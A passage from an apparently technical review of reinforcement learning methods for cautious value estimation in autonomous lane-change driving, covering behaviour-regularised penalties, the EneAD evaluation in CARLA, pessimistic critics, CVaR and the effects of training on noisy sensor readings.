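The formula comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded experiences. Extrapolation error is especially harmful there because no new experience corrects it. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduces this error because the critic has data there.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought several such methods into one framework, BRAC. It offers two places for the penalty. Policy regularisation puts it in the actor's objective only. A value penalty puts it in the critic's target as well, which amounts to a new definition of value:

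$$V(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[r_t - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. Every future departure counts as a negative reward. Wu and colleagues compared the variants on four simulated locomotion tasks, with five datasets for each. The value penalty usually did slightly better but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. No choice of $D$ was consistently best, so the plain squared distance in EneAD is probably not a major disadvantage.

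*FOCAL* (2020), which applied the framework to learning across related tasks from recorded data, found a worse side effect. On complex tasks, training usually converged only with an extremely strong value penalty, which made the Q-values hugely negative and the gradients explode. With policy regularisation alone, the Q-values stayed close to the true values.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the critic's penalty. They took TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, added the squared distance to the actor's objective and normalised the inputs. The resulting algorithm, TD3+BC (BC stands for "behaviour cloning", or direct imitation), matched the best methods then available in less than half the training time. The squared distance is at most 4 for an action between −1 and 1, but Q-values can be any size, so they divided the Q-term by the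 average Q-value. AUTO's actor loss contains the same division, but EneAD's target doesn't, so the effect of its $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

Fujimoto and Gu also reported that the scores of policies trained offline, including their own, varied widely from one episode to the next even when the average was good. This weakness matters for cars.

In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) put the penalty back into the critic but set its strength separately from the actor's. Their method, ReBRAC, has the same target as EneAD, and Xia and colleagues cite it as their inspiration. Tarasov and colleagues also removed ReBRAC's components one at a time. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the full method averaged 72.2, compared with 11.4 without the actor's penalty and 71.5 without the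 critic's. On the walking and running tasks, ReBRAC did marginally better without the critic's penalty (81.1 against 80.6). The critic's penalty, which is what EneAD adds to AUTO, therefore made little difference in offline learning.

Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, have since removed the critic's penalty because its effect had been small and its strength would need tuning for each environment. The new version averaged 74.8 across ten groups of tasks, against 52.3 for the next-best method, but they made so many other changes that the score doesn't show the effect of removing the penalty. The best strength can vary even on the same data. When *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) tuned ReBRAC on one set of recordings of a hopping robot under four reward functions, the best strength for the critic's penalty was 0.5 under three of them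 and 0.001 under the other.

*BRAC+* (2021) still offers an argument for constraining the critic. It proves, under mild assumptions, that Q-values can diverge even when a penalty keeps the policy's updates close to the data. To prevent this, it limits the critic's gradient instead of the distance between actions.

EneAD, however, learns online, while the car drives in the simulator, so $a'$ comes from an earlier version of the same policy, plus any random variation added for exploration. The penalty therefore mostly measures how much the policy has changed since $a'$ was recorded. Xia and colleagues accordingly say its purpose is to prevent large policy updates. The penalty should shrink as the policy settles and new experiences replace old ones. It is also less necessary online, because an agent that keeps driving can discover that it has overrated an action. When Tarasov and colleagues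 let ReBRAC continue learning online, they switched off the critic's penalty for simplicity, and the average score still rose from 55.0 to 91.1.

### The test in traffic

Xia and colleagues tested EneAD in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using 44 routes for training and 11 for testing, with varied weather and traffic. Real detection networks processed the simulated camera and lidar data, so the policy faced real detection errors instead of artificial noise. The comparison includes P-DDPG, which merges the three proposals into one continuous action, and P-DQN, which keeps them separate. RBP-DQN is the learning algorithm from AUTO.

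| Method | Where the penalty acts | TTC values under 4 s (%) | Average speed (m/s) | Acceleration change (m/s²) | Deceleration of vehicle behind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DDPG | nowhere | 6.42 | 18.08 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| P-DQN | nowhere | 4.37 | 18.17 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| RBP-DQN | actor | 3.45 | 18.31 | 1.14 | 0.52 |
| EneAD | actor and critic | 2.13 | 18.38 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Adding the critic's penalty cut the share of short TTCs by 38%, the acceleration change by 19% and the deceleration of the vehicle behind by 15%. Taken at face value, it improved safety more than the actor's penalty did, since RBP-DQN's share of short TTCs is only 21% below P-DQN's. Tarasov and colleagues found the reverse. Learning online in traffic may be different, or the result may be partly luck. Xia and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each policy or how much the results varied, and they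 tested on only 11 routes.

According to the text, EneAD drives slightly slower than RBP-DQN because it is more cautious, but in the table it is marginally faster, at 18.38 against 18.31 m/s. If the table is right, lower average speed can't explain the improvement in TTC.

There were no collisions in the end-to-end test, which compared whole systems including their perception, so the safety comparison relies on proxies. In both AUTO and EneAD, these are nearly the same quantities that the reward already contains. An agent that learned its task better would improve on all of them, whether or not the other agents had inflated Q-values.

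AUTO also calculates TTC only for the vehicle ahead. If EneAD does the same, pulling out in front of a fast vehicle approaching from behind wouldn't lower TTC. It would show up in that vehicle's deceleration, the measure that improved least.

Xia and colleagues credit the improvement to less overestimation of aggressive actions, but they report no Q-values. Lower Q-values alone wouldn't have shown less overestimation, because the penalty is now part of the value. A policy that collects rewards worth 10 can have a Q-value of 6.4. A fair check would have to add the penalties back before comparing Q-values with actual rewards for each manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues found that Q-values were a poor guide to performance even when they looked reasonable.

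It is also unknown how much of the gain has to do with perception errors. Testing this would require running both policies with exact positions and again with the detectors. If EneAD's lead over RBP-DQN stayed the same, the penalty would be improving driving in general, not robustness to wrong readings. Xia and colleagues did vary the perception accuracy required of EneAD, measured by a detection score between 0 and 1. Safety and stability were drastically worse at required scores of 0.69 to 0.72 than at 0.73 or 0.74, so EneAD still depends heavily on good perception. It may depend on it less than RBP-DQN does, but they didn't run the same test on RBP-DQN.

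Xia and colleagues tested AUTO, which penalises only the actor, under different driving conditions with perceived features that were off by 3% to 18%. The car spent 1.8% of the time with a TTC under 4 seconds in normal conditions, 2.7% at night, 6.3% in rain and 10.3% in fog. When they removed past observations from the policy's input, the figure for rain rose to 9.8%. Giving the policy a short history therefore reduced risky time in rain by about a third, which is close to the improvement from EneAD's critic penalty, though in a different test.

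### What the penalty leaves unconstrained

The EneAD paper doesn't specify which of the three proposals the penalty compares with the recorded action. The recorded action is labelled with its lane decision, but $\pi(s')$ has no such label. The program may compare actions for the same decision, such as the current lane-keeping proposal with a recorded lane-keeping action. If so, the penalty doesn't affect the choice of lane.

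Perhaps the program instead uses the proposal with the highest Q-value, and so sometimes compares a lane change with lane keeping. Those two actions can be almost identical numerically. At 18 m/s, a lane change takes about one degree of steering. If the program rescales AUTO's range of 60 degrees each way to run from −1 to 1, one degree is a difference of 0.017, whose square is about 0.0003. The difference between gentle acceleration and firm braking could be 1. On that scale, the decision to pull out would barely affect the penalty, while a change in braking would affect it strongly. Measuring the angle in degrees would give steering more weight, but Xia and colleagues don't specify the units.

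The penalty compares the policy's actions with past behaviour, even when that behaviour was a mistake. Suppose the car once pulled out and accelerated into a closing gap, and the policy has since learned to brake there. The penalty now lowers the target for the preceding action because the policy has improved. Conversely, an agent that overrates overtaking because its first 25 attempts happened to go well incurs no penalty if it keeps overtaking in the same way. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) attributes this to ReBRAC's penalty acting on the actions and not on the value that the critic assigns to them.

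One solution is to compare the policy with better driving. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, trained on simulated drives by deliberately noisy policies, some of which ended in collisions, so copying the recorded actions would have meant copying the crashes. Their program finds the two nearest points on a human driver's route, interpolates between the paths that start there, and pulls the actor towards the available action most similar to the interpolated path. They report a substantially lower collision rate than for policies that only imitate. EneAD has no such reference and compares the policy only with the agent's own past.

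The penalty also does not directly limit sensitivity to the observation, because it compares two actions for the same recorded state. If a policy pulls out whenever the reported TTC is above four seconds, and the buffer was filled by that same policy, the deviation is zero everywhere and so is the penalty. Yet errors of 3 m and 2 m/s still make the car pull out in front of the faster vehicle. The buffer can also preserve the mistake, since it stores the state as the detectors reported it, and the recorded action is then a response to a gap of 45 m when the true gap was 42 m. To limit how much the action changes with the reading, training would have to compare the policy's responses to two different readings of the same traffic.

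## What other methods make value estimates more cautious?

EneAD lowers a target when the policy departs from what the car did before. Most other cautious methods don't consider past behaviour. Many train a second critic, on the assumption that two critics will rarely make the same mistake about the same action.

### One critic chooses, another scores

Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. One picks the next action and the other supplies its value:

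$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\Big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\Big)$$

If $Q_A$ overrates an action by chance, $Q_B$ is no more likely to overrate that action than any other. When three actions are each worth 10, the target therefore uses 10 on average, so the maximisation bias is gone. But when the actions differ in value, $Q_A$ sometimes picks the wrong one, and the target is too low on average. In the earlier example, keeping lane was worth 10 and overtaking 9.5, and noisy estimates favoured overtaking 40% of the time. The double estimate averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 9.8, which is 0.2 too low, whereas the plain maximum was 0.6 too high.

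This corrects the learning target but not the car's choice of action. The program updates only one of the two sets of estimates at each step, so each set learns from half the experiences and is noisier than a single set would be. Averaging the two sets only recovers the lost precision, and a car that acts on the average would still overtake wrongly about 40% of the time.

Schmitt-Förster and Sutter object that nobody can control how large the underestimation gets. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can also give learning several fixed points, some with suboptimal policies. Double DQN, the deep version of double Q-learning, chooses actions with the current network and scores them with an older copy. The two networks share much of their training history and therefore some of their errors, which may be one reason Double DQN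 did not stand out in the highway comparison of DQN variants.

### The lower of two critics, and a missed gap

TD3, the actor-critic algorithm behind TD3+BC, trains two critics and uses the lower value:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big), \qquad a' = \pi(s')$$

Half the distance between two numbers is their standard deviation, so the lower number equals their average minus one standard deviation. Nauman and colleagues therefore treat the minimum as the $\beta = 1$ case of a general rule, the average minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation.

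If both critics have independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation $s$, the lower of their two values for a given action is too low by $0.56s$ on average. When three actions are equally good, picking the highest of these lower values gives an estimate only $0.13s$ too high, compared with $0.85s$ for one critic. Taking the lower value therefore corrects the bias about the right amount on a half-empty road, where the bias was largest. Behind a stationary queue, there was hardly any bias to remove, so the estimate is too low by the full $0.56s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and fresh errors in every round, this underestimate would build up to about $5s$.

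A safe merge can fall victim to this. Suppose the car is stuck behind the truck, and the nearest vehicle in the left lane is 90 m back and closing at 12 m/s, a TTC of 7.5 seconds. Merging is truly worth 6.0 and staying 5.4. The car has seldom merged, so its critics disagree about it:

| | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Average | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
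| Stay | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The averages are exactly right and favour merging, but the lower values favour staying, so a car that ranks manoeuvres by the lower values stays behind the truck. The target for the previous step is also lower. With a reward of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 5.27 instead of 5.9, which makes getting into position for the gap less attractive.

Suppose each critic's error has a standard deviation of 1.0 for merging and 0.2 for staying. A car that uses the lower values then rejects this safe merge 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a car that uses the averages. The lower values help when the gap is bad. If merging is truly worth 4.8, the car accepts it 10% of the time using the lower values and 20% using the averages. Either mistake lowers the expected return by 0.6, because the Q-values already include the risk of a crash. If the two kinds of gap were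 equally common, the cautious car would choose wrongly 26% of the time instead of 20%. Its caution helps if the critics tend to understate the danger, as they may when crashes are rare in the training data.

### Charging for disagreement

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, go further and subtract a multiple of the spread from the minimum:

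$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_i Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\,\sigma_Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With two critics, this equals their average minus $(1+\alpha)\sigma_Q$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the value of the merge above would drop from 5.1 to 4.92, while a manoeuvre on which the critics agree would keep its value.

They tested the penalty on six simulated walking and running tasks, none involving traffic, with five training runs for each setting. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the best setting on average, scores rose by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC, another standard actor-critic algorithm. These averages use each run's best score, and some scores fell sharply. SAC's score on the four-legged "ant" fell from 6,300 to 4,500 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and to 3,600 at $\alpha = 1$. When the program learned from recorded data, the best penalty strength depended on the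 behaviour recorded: 1.0 for random, 0.1 for moderately good and 0.5 for expert.

Soffair and Katz also show that disagreement between the critics falls during training under their penalty, but critics can agree and still be wrong, for example because of perception errors. If the detector reports a gap of 45 m when the true gap is 42 m, both critics may assign similar values to the 45 m gap, making the penalty close to zero.

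The results of Nauman and colleagues cast doubt on making critics pessimistic. They combined methods for doing so, including taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, with general techniques for stabilising neural networks. Adding pessimism to an agent that already used the general techniques often made it considerably worse. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of the network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so, but it did poorly on the robot-arm tasks, where a different normalisation worked better. One pessimistic method, which adjusts its level of pessimism according to the rewards the agent earns, still performed well on the walking tasks.

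Robust averaging, the 2RA method of Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, lets the designer set the amount of pessimism directly. The program keeps $N$ estimates, averages them, and assumes that the truth is the worst set of values within a distance $\sqrt{\rho}$ of the average. For a table of Q-values, this worst case has a simple form:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\max_{a'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s',a') - \sqrt{\rho}\right]$$

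Averaging reduces the errors that make the maximum too high, and $\rho$ reduces the overestimation that remains. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter prove that the underestimation stays within a limit set by $\rho$ if the true average lies within the assumed distance. They also prove that the method reaches the correct Q-values if $\rho$ shrinks to zero during training. Each step updates only one of the $N$ estimates, so learning is slow unless the designer raises the learning rate. Their theory suggests multiplying it by $N$.

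In the table version, the penalty lowers the value of every action in every state by the same amount, so it cannot target overtaking specifically. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.5$, a permanent penalty lowers the value of every continuing drive by 4.5. A crash that ends the episode is not penalised, so crashing can look slightly less bad than it did before. When the critic is a linear function of features, the penalty varies with the size of the features, and the ranking of actions can change.

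### Penalising what the data do not contain

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the target alone and adds a term to the critic's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \kappa\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so training pushes down the highest estimates and pushes up the estimate for the recorded action. Suppose the recorded driver kept lane and the critic's estimates are 6.9 for going left, 5.4 for keeping lane and 3.0 for going right. Going left receives 80% of the downward push, keeping lane 18% and going right 2%. Keeping lane also receives the whole upward push, so its estimate rises.

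The conservative penalty in CQL addresses extrapolation error, but it lowers the value of manoeuvres that are absent from the data, whether or not they are dangerous. If the recorded drivers seldom used safe gaps, the learned policy will tend to wait as well. In Soffair and Katz's comparison, adding CQL to TD3+BC lengthened training by about a fifth and cut the average score by 22.5% on recordings of moderately good behaviour, though it made little difference on the random and expert recordings. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps the penalty but builds targets from several recorded steps instead of one, so that more of each target consists of rewards the agent received.

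### A cap on future value

Value clipping is the simplest method of all. The program caps the next state's value at a threshold $\lambda$:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\Big(\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\, \lambda\Big)$$

This stops runaway overestimates, but *Clipped Q-Learning* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives it a deeper interpretation: capping values makes the agent behave as if it were preparing for a worst-case change in its environment. The formulas of Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, make it possible to see why. They let an adversary replace the usual transition probabilities $P_0$ with others, $P$, at a price:

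$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V(s')\big] + \lambda\, D(P, P_0)\Big)$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state. $D$ is the total variation distance, meaning the amount of probability that the adversary has to move to turn $P_0$ into $P$. Assume there is a failure state worth 0 and nothing is worth less. If the adversary moves 1% of the probability from a state worth $v$ to the failure state, the expected value falls by $0.01v$ and the adversary pays $0.01\lambda$. The move is worthwhile exactly when $v$ exceeds $\lambda$. Once the adversary has made every worthwhile move, a next state worth more than $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda$, all of it in fees, and any other state contributes its own value. The minimum is therefore

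$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0}\big[\min(V(s'), \lambda)\big],$$

which is the average of the clipped target. The program never has to simulate the adversary. It trains on ordinary experiences.

Suppose overtaking leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and otherwise to a crash worth 0, while keeping lane always leads to a state worth 6. Without a cap, overtaking has the higher expected value, 9.9 against 6. With a cap of 7 it is still higher, 6.93 against 6. With a cap of 5, keeping lane is better, 5 against 4.95, because both good outcomes now count as 5 and the actions differ only in the chance of a crash. However, a car with that cap is also indifferent between a good lane and an excellent one, and has little reason to make progress. If the worst state is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold has to be $\lambda - 50$ for the argument to hold.

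*Clipped Q-Learning* also proves that the clipped version learns efficiently and reports that clipping made a deep Q-learning method more robust when the test environment differed from the training one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses clipping for a different purpose. It clips reward estimates so that corrupted training data cannot push the Q-values beyond a fixed bound.

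### Which regulariser protects against what

In the older robust MDPs, the adversary pays no price but has to stay within a fixed set $\mathcal{U}$, as in the robust Bellman equation in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V(s')\big]$$

*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form with a limit on total variation. A low penalty corresponds to a large uncertainty set.

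Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out what a penalty on the policy protects against. Let $\pi_s$ be the list of probabilities with which the policy takes each action in state $s$, and let the rewards $r_s$ for those actions be wrong by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\alpha$. The worst case is

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha} \langle \pi_s,\, r_s + \delta \rangle = \langle \pi_s, r_s \rangle - \alpha \|\pi_s\|.$$

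The right-hand side is the ordinary expected reward minus a penalty on the policy, so training with the penalty is equivalent to training for the worst-case reward. A policy that always takes the same action has $\|\pi_s\| = 1$, and one that splits evenly among three actions has $\|\pi_s\| = 0.58$. The penalty therefore favours policies that spread their choices across actions, which makes sense when it is unclear which action has the highest reward. Derman and colleagues show that uncertain transitions require an additional term that grows with the values, because a change in where the car ends up matters more when the possible destinations differ greatly in value. Using penalties is faster in practice because the program subtracts a term instead of solving a worst-case problem at every update.

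| Change to the learning | Worst case it provably covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the policy alone | Wrong rewards | Derman and colleagues |
| Penalty on the policy and on the size of the values | Wrong rewards and changed transitions | Derman and colleagues |
| Cap on the next state's value | Changed transitions, at a price | *Clipped Q-Learning* |
| Average of estimates minus $\sqrt{\rho}$ | Errors in the critic's own estimates | Schmitt-Förster and Sutter |

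EneAD's penalty most resembles the top row, because it penalises the policy's actions regardless of the next state's value. The theorem does not strictly cover EneAD, because it applies to probabilities over a finite list of actions, whereas EneAD penalises the distance between two continuous actions.

All four results assume that the car observes its true state. A misread gap breaks that assumption without changing the rewards or the physics. Treating the misreading as a change in transitions, so that the car chooses an action suited to a 45 m gap and gets the outcome for a 42 m gap, would make the policy too cautious. The set of permitted transitions would have to be wide enough to turn a safe merge into a near-crash, and an agent that prepared for that at every step would hardly ever merge. A cautious policy may still keep a margin that absorbs small sensing errors, but the proofs do not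 guarantee one.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) appears to be an exception because it deals with perturbed observations. It proves that the ordinary optimal policy is also the robust one, assuming that small perturbations do not change which action is best. That assumption fails in the lane-change example, which is difficult because small perturbations do change the best action.

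### Acting on the worst outcomes

The methods so far adjust a single number for each action. Distributional RL instead learns how the total reward varies from one attempt to the next. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the critic learns the distribution of $r + \gamma Z(s', a')$ in place of its average. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) use the learned distribution to correct overestimation more strongly in some places than in others. Other researchers use it to avoid risk, by choosing the action with the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns:

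$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\right]$$

$F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the return below which a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the average. The overtake that earned 1 point, or lost 50 with probability 0.01, had an average of 0.49. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR covers the worst tenth of outcomes, which consists of crashes (1% of all outcomes) and successes (9%), so it equals (−0.5 + 0.09)/0.1 = −4.1. A car that could earn a steady 0.4 by keeping its lane would overtake if it maximised the average, but keep its lane if it maximised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

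CVaR is also the lowest average return that an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, so here the car acts as if one overtake in ten ended in a crash. Again, the adversary changes what happens but not what the car observes. CVaR also accounts for crashes only if the critic has learned that they can happen. An agent whose first 25 overtakes all went well would learn a return of 1 with no spread, so its CVaR would also be 1.

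Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) tested this idea under perception noise in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*. Their simulated car had to cross or merge at intersections where obstacles hid some of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds, it used its last five observations to choose one of three values of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The reported distances and speeds of other vehicles had random errors. During training, these errors had base standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m/s, which scaled with distance.

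A separate safety layer checked each action. It assumed that a hidden vehicle was approaching at top speed from the nearest point the car couldn't see. It also assumed that the measurements of every visible vehicle were off by three standard deviations and that each of these vehicles would behave in the worst way. If the car could no longer stop before the conflict zone or clear it in time, the layer replaced the action with an emergency manoeuvre. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 1 for proposing an action that the layer rejected.

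Kamran and colleagues trained one distributional agent for all levels of caution by drawing a new $\alpha$ at random for each training episode, so users could adjust $\alpha$ later without retraining. They compared the agent with plain DQN and with a rule that always took the fastest action the layer allowed. They measured interference as the sum of squared emergency jerks per episode, where one full-strength emergency command adds 25. They tried ten values of $\alpha$ for the distributional agent and reported the fastest and the most comfortable.

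| Policy | No noise: time (s) | No noise: interference | Noise of 2 m: time (s) | Noise of 2 m: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional, fastest $\alpha$ | 9.80 | 25.03 | 8.80 | 43.09 |
| Distributional, most comfortable $\alpha$ | 11.73 | 10.00 | 11.08 | 25.50 |
| Plain DQN | 20.00 | 10.79 | 21.40 | 14.17 |
| Fastest allowed action | 7.69 | 83.59 | 7.75 | 92.29 |

In these tests, 30% of the other drivers gave way. When 70% gave way, the comfortable setting took 12.16 seconds with an interference of 18.83, and DQN took 21.25 seconds with an interference of 20.10. Moving from the fastest setting to the most comfortable one added about two seconds per crossing and cut interference by 41–60%.

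They then raised the base noise to as much as 5 m and 10 m/s, five times the training level. The distributional agent needed more interference as the noise grew, and lowering $\alpha$ reduced the interference. DQN needed little interference at any noise level, but its crossings took about twice as long as the others', so it had the worst utility. Interference alone is therefore a misleading measure of robustness. With noise of 2 m and few cooperative drivers, DQN needed less interference than even the most comfortable distributional setting, apparently because it waited so long.

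DQN has no correction for overestimation, yet it was the most timid learner here, which also counts against a simple link between plain Q-learning and aggression. Kamran and colleagues attribute this timidity to penalties from a worst-case safety layer, which tend to make an agent either extremely conservative or dependent on frequent interventions. Risk aversion cannot explain why the distributional agent was faster, because making it less risk-averse by raising $\alpha$ increased its speed further.

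No policy crashed in any of these tests because the safety layer prevented it. The simulator limited all errors to three standard deviations, the same limit the layer allowed for, and did not simulate a detector that misses a visible vehicle. The tests therefore measure how often the safety layer has to intervene and how quickly the policy drives, but not how the policy would perform without it.

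In *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Toadere (2025) removed the safety layer and counted crashes. Toadere compared ordinary QR-DQN, another distributional learner, with versions that choose actions by the lowest 10% or 40% of estimated returns. Training was short, at 50,000 steps, but the thesis used five training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

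On the three-lane motorway used for training, DQN crashed in 20.4% of episodes, QR-DQN in 15.4%, and the two cautious versions in 5.7% and 8.7%. The cautious versions also had slightly higher average reward than DQN. With six lanes, DQN crashed in 20.8% of episodes and the 40% version in 2.6%. When surrounding drivers behaved aggressively, crash rates rose to 24.5% for DQN, 25.0% for QR-DQN and 13.0% for the 10% version.

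Toadere attributes DQN's weakness partly to overestimation but did not compare its Q-values with actual returns. The tests also changed the traffic but kept the observations accurate, so they measure robustness to different surroundings. In traffic 50% denser than in training, every method crashed in more than 80% of episodes, with DQN crashing least often, at 81.4%. Toadere suspects that the distributional agents had not trained enough for such conditions. Another possibility is that choosing actions by their worst outcomes offers little guidance when every available action might end in a crash.

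## What changes when a policy trains on randomly noisy observations?

Toadere's agents learned from exact observations. A policy that will have to act on inaccurate readings could instead train on them, and what it learns depends on which of two methods is used. In the first, the simulator has the true state and adds noise only to the network's input, so the learning target stays accurate. In the second, the learner never has access to the true state, so both its observations and its targets contain sensing errors.

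### Noise as a penalty on steepness

In the first arrangement, the program computes the target $y$ from the true next state, but the network reads $s + \varepsilon$ in place of $s$. The error $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, independently of the others. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$Q(s+\varepsilon, a) \approx Q(s,a) + \varepsilon^{\top}\nabla_s Q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon,$$

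where $\nabla_s Q$ lists the slopes of $Q$ with respect to the inputs and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\varepsilon$ average to zero, each squared error averages to $\sigma^2$, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s+\varepsilon,a) - y)^2\big] \approx (Q - y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla_s Q\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(Q-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

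The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises steepness. Unlike EneAD's penalty, this one limits sensitivity to the readings. If the value of pulling out rises by 0.3 per metre of gap, range noise of 1.5 m adds 1.5² × 0.3² ≈ 0.2 to the loss, and noise of 3 m adds 0.8.

The usual account leaves out the third term, which depends on curvature. Bishop showed in 1995 that this is justified in supervised learning with small noise: once the network fits the average target, $Q - y$ averages to nearly zero, which makes the term negligible. This is less certain in Q-learning, because the targets move as the network learns, and $Q - y$ can keep the same sign for a long time.

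A flatter Q-function doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, either. Suppose the Q-value of pulling out exceeds that of keeping lane by $0.3\,(g - 42)$, where $g$ is the gap in metres. If training halves the slope, the difference becomes $0.15\,(g-42)$, and the car still pulls out at any reading above 42 m.

The expansion also fails where the value changes abruptly within the width of the noise, as it does near a collision. There the network can only learn an average of the values on either side of the drop, which can shift the point at which the car decides to go.

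### Noise in the target

A program that adds noise to everything the simulator reports will also corrupt the next state, so the target becomes $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s' + \varepsilon', a')$. In the earlier example, readings that were 3 m too high or too low raised the maximum by 0.45. More generally, suppose two actions are equally good in the true state, and each metre of error changes the difference between their values by $k$. Bell-curve noise then raises the expected maximum by

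$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, k\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,k\sigma.$$

For $k = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1.5$ m, this overestimation is 0.18, and it would build up to 1.6 at a discount factor of 0.9 if it occurred in every state. The overestimation grows in proportion to $\sigma$, but the steepness penalty grows with $\sigma^2$, so halving the noise removes three-quarters of the smoothing and only half of the overestimation.

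More training won't remove the overestimation bias caused by sensor noise, because each new target contains a fresh error. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that when Q-estimates are noisy because data are scarce, both the noise and the bias shrink as samples accumulate. An experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) imitated these repeated errors by adding Gaussian noise to the next state's Q-values in every target. Q-learning converged faster than a variant that averages over the policy's own actions, but it settled on values above the optimum.

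In a simulator, an easy fix is to add noise to the network's current input but compute the target from the true next state. This causes a different kind of overestimation, because the target assumes the best action for the true next state, as if the car's sensors became perfect one step from now. The network will therefore overestimate the value of a merge that depends on an accurate reading halfway through.

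### When the true state stays hidden

A learner in the second arrangement has only the observation $o$. Training on squared error moves its estimate towards the average of all the targets that followed the same observation and action:

$$Q(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid o, a\,] = \int p(s \mid o)\; \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s, a\,]\; ds.$$

The network learns an average over the true states that could have produced the reading, weighted by how often each did so in training, so nobody has to supply the probabilities. This averaging also removes much of the inflation of the maximum described earlier.

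Suppose gaps in the training traffic average 30 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 m. The sensor reports a gap of 10 m. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate of the true gap weights the reading and the average by their precision:

$$\hat g = \frac{10^2 \cdot 10 + 5^2 \cdot 30}{10^2 + 5^2} = 14 \text{ m}, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{10^2 \cdot 5^2}{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 4.5 \text{ m}.$$

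The estimate is higher than the reading because gaps that short are rare in this traffic, so a reading that short is often an error. Even so, the chance that the true gap is under 8 m is $\Phi((8-14)/4.47)$, or about 9%.

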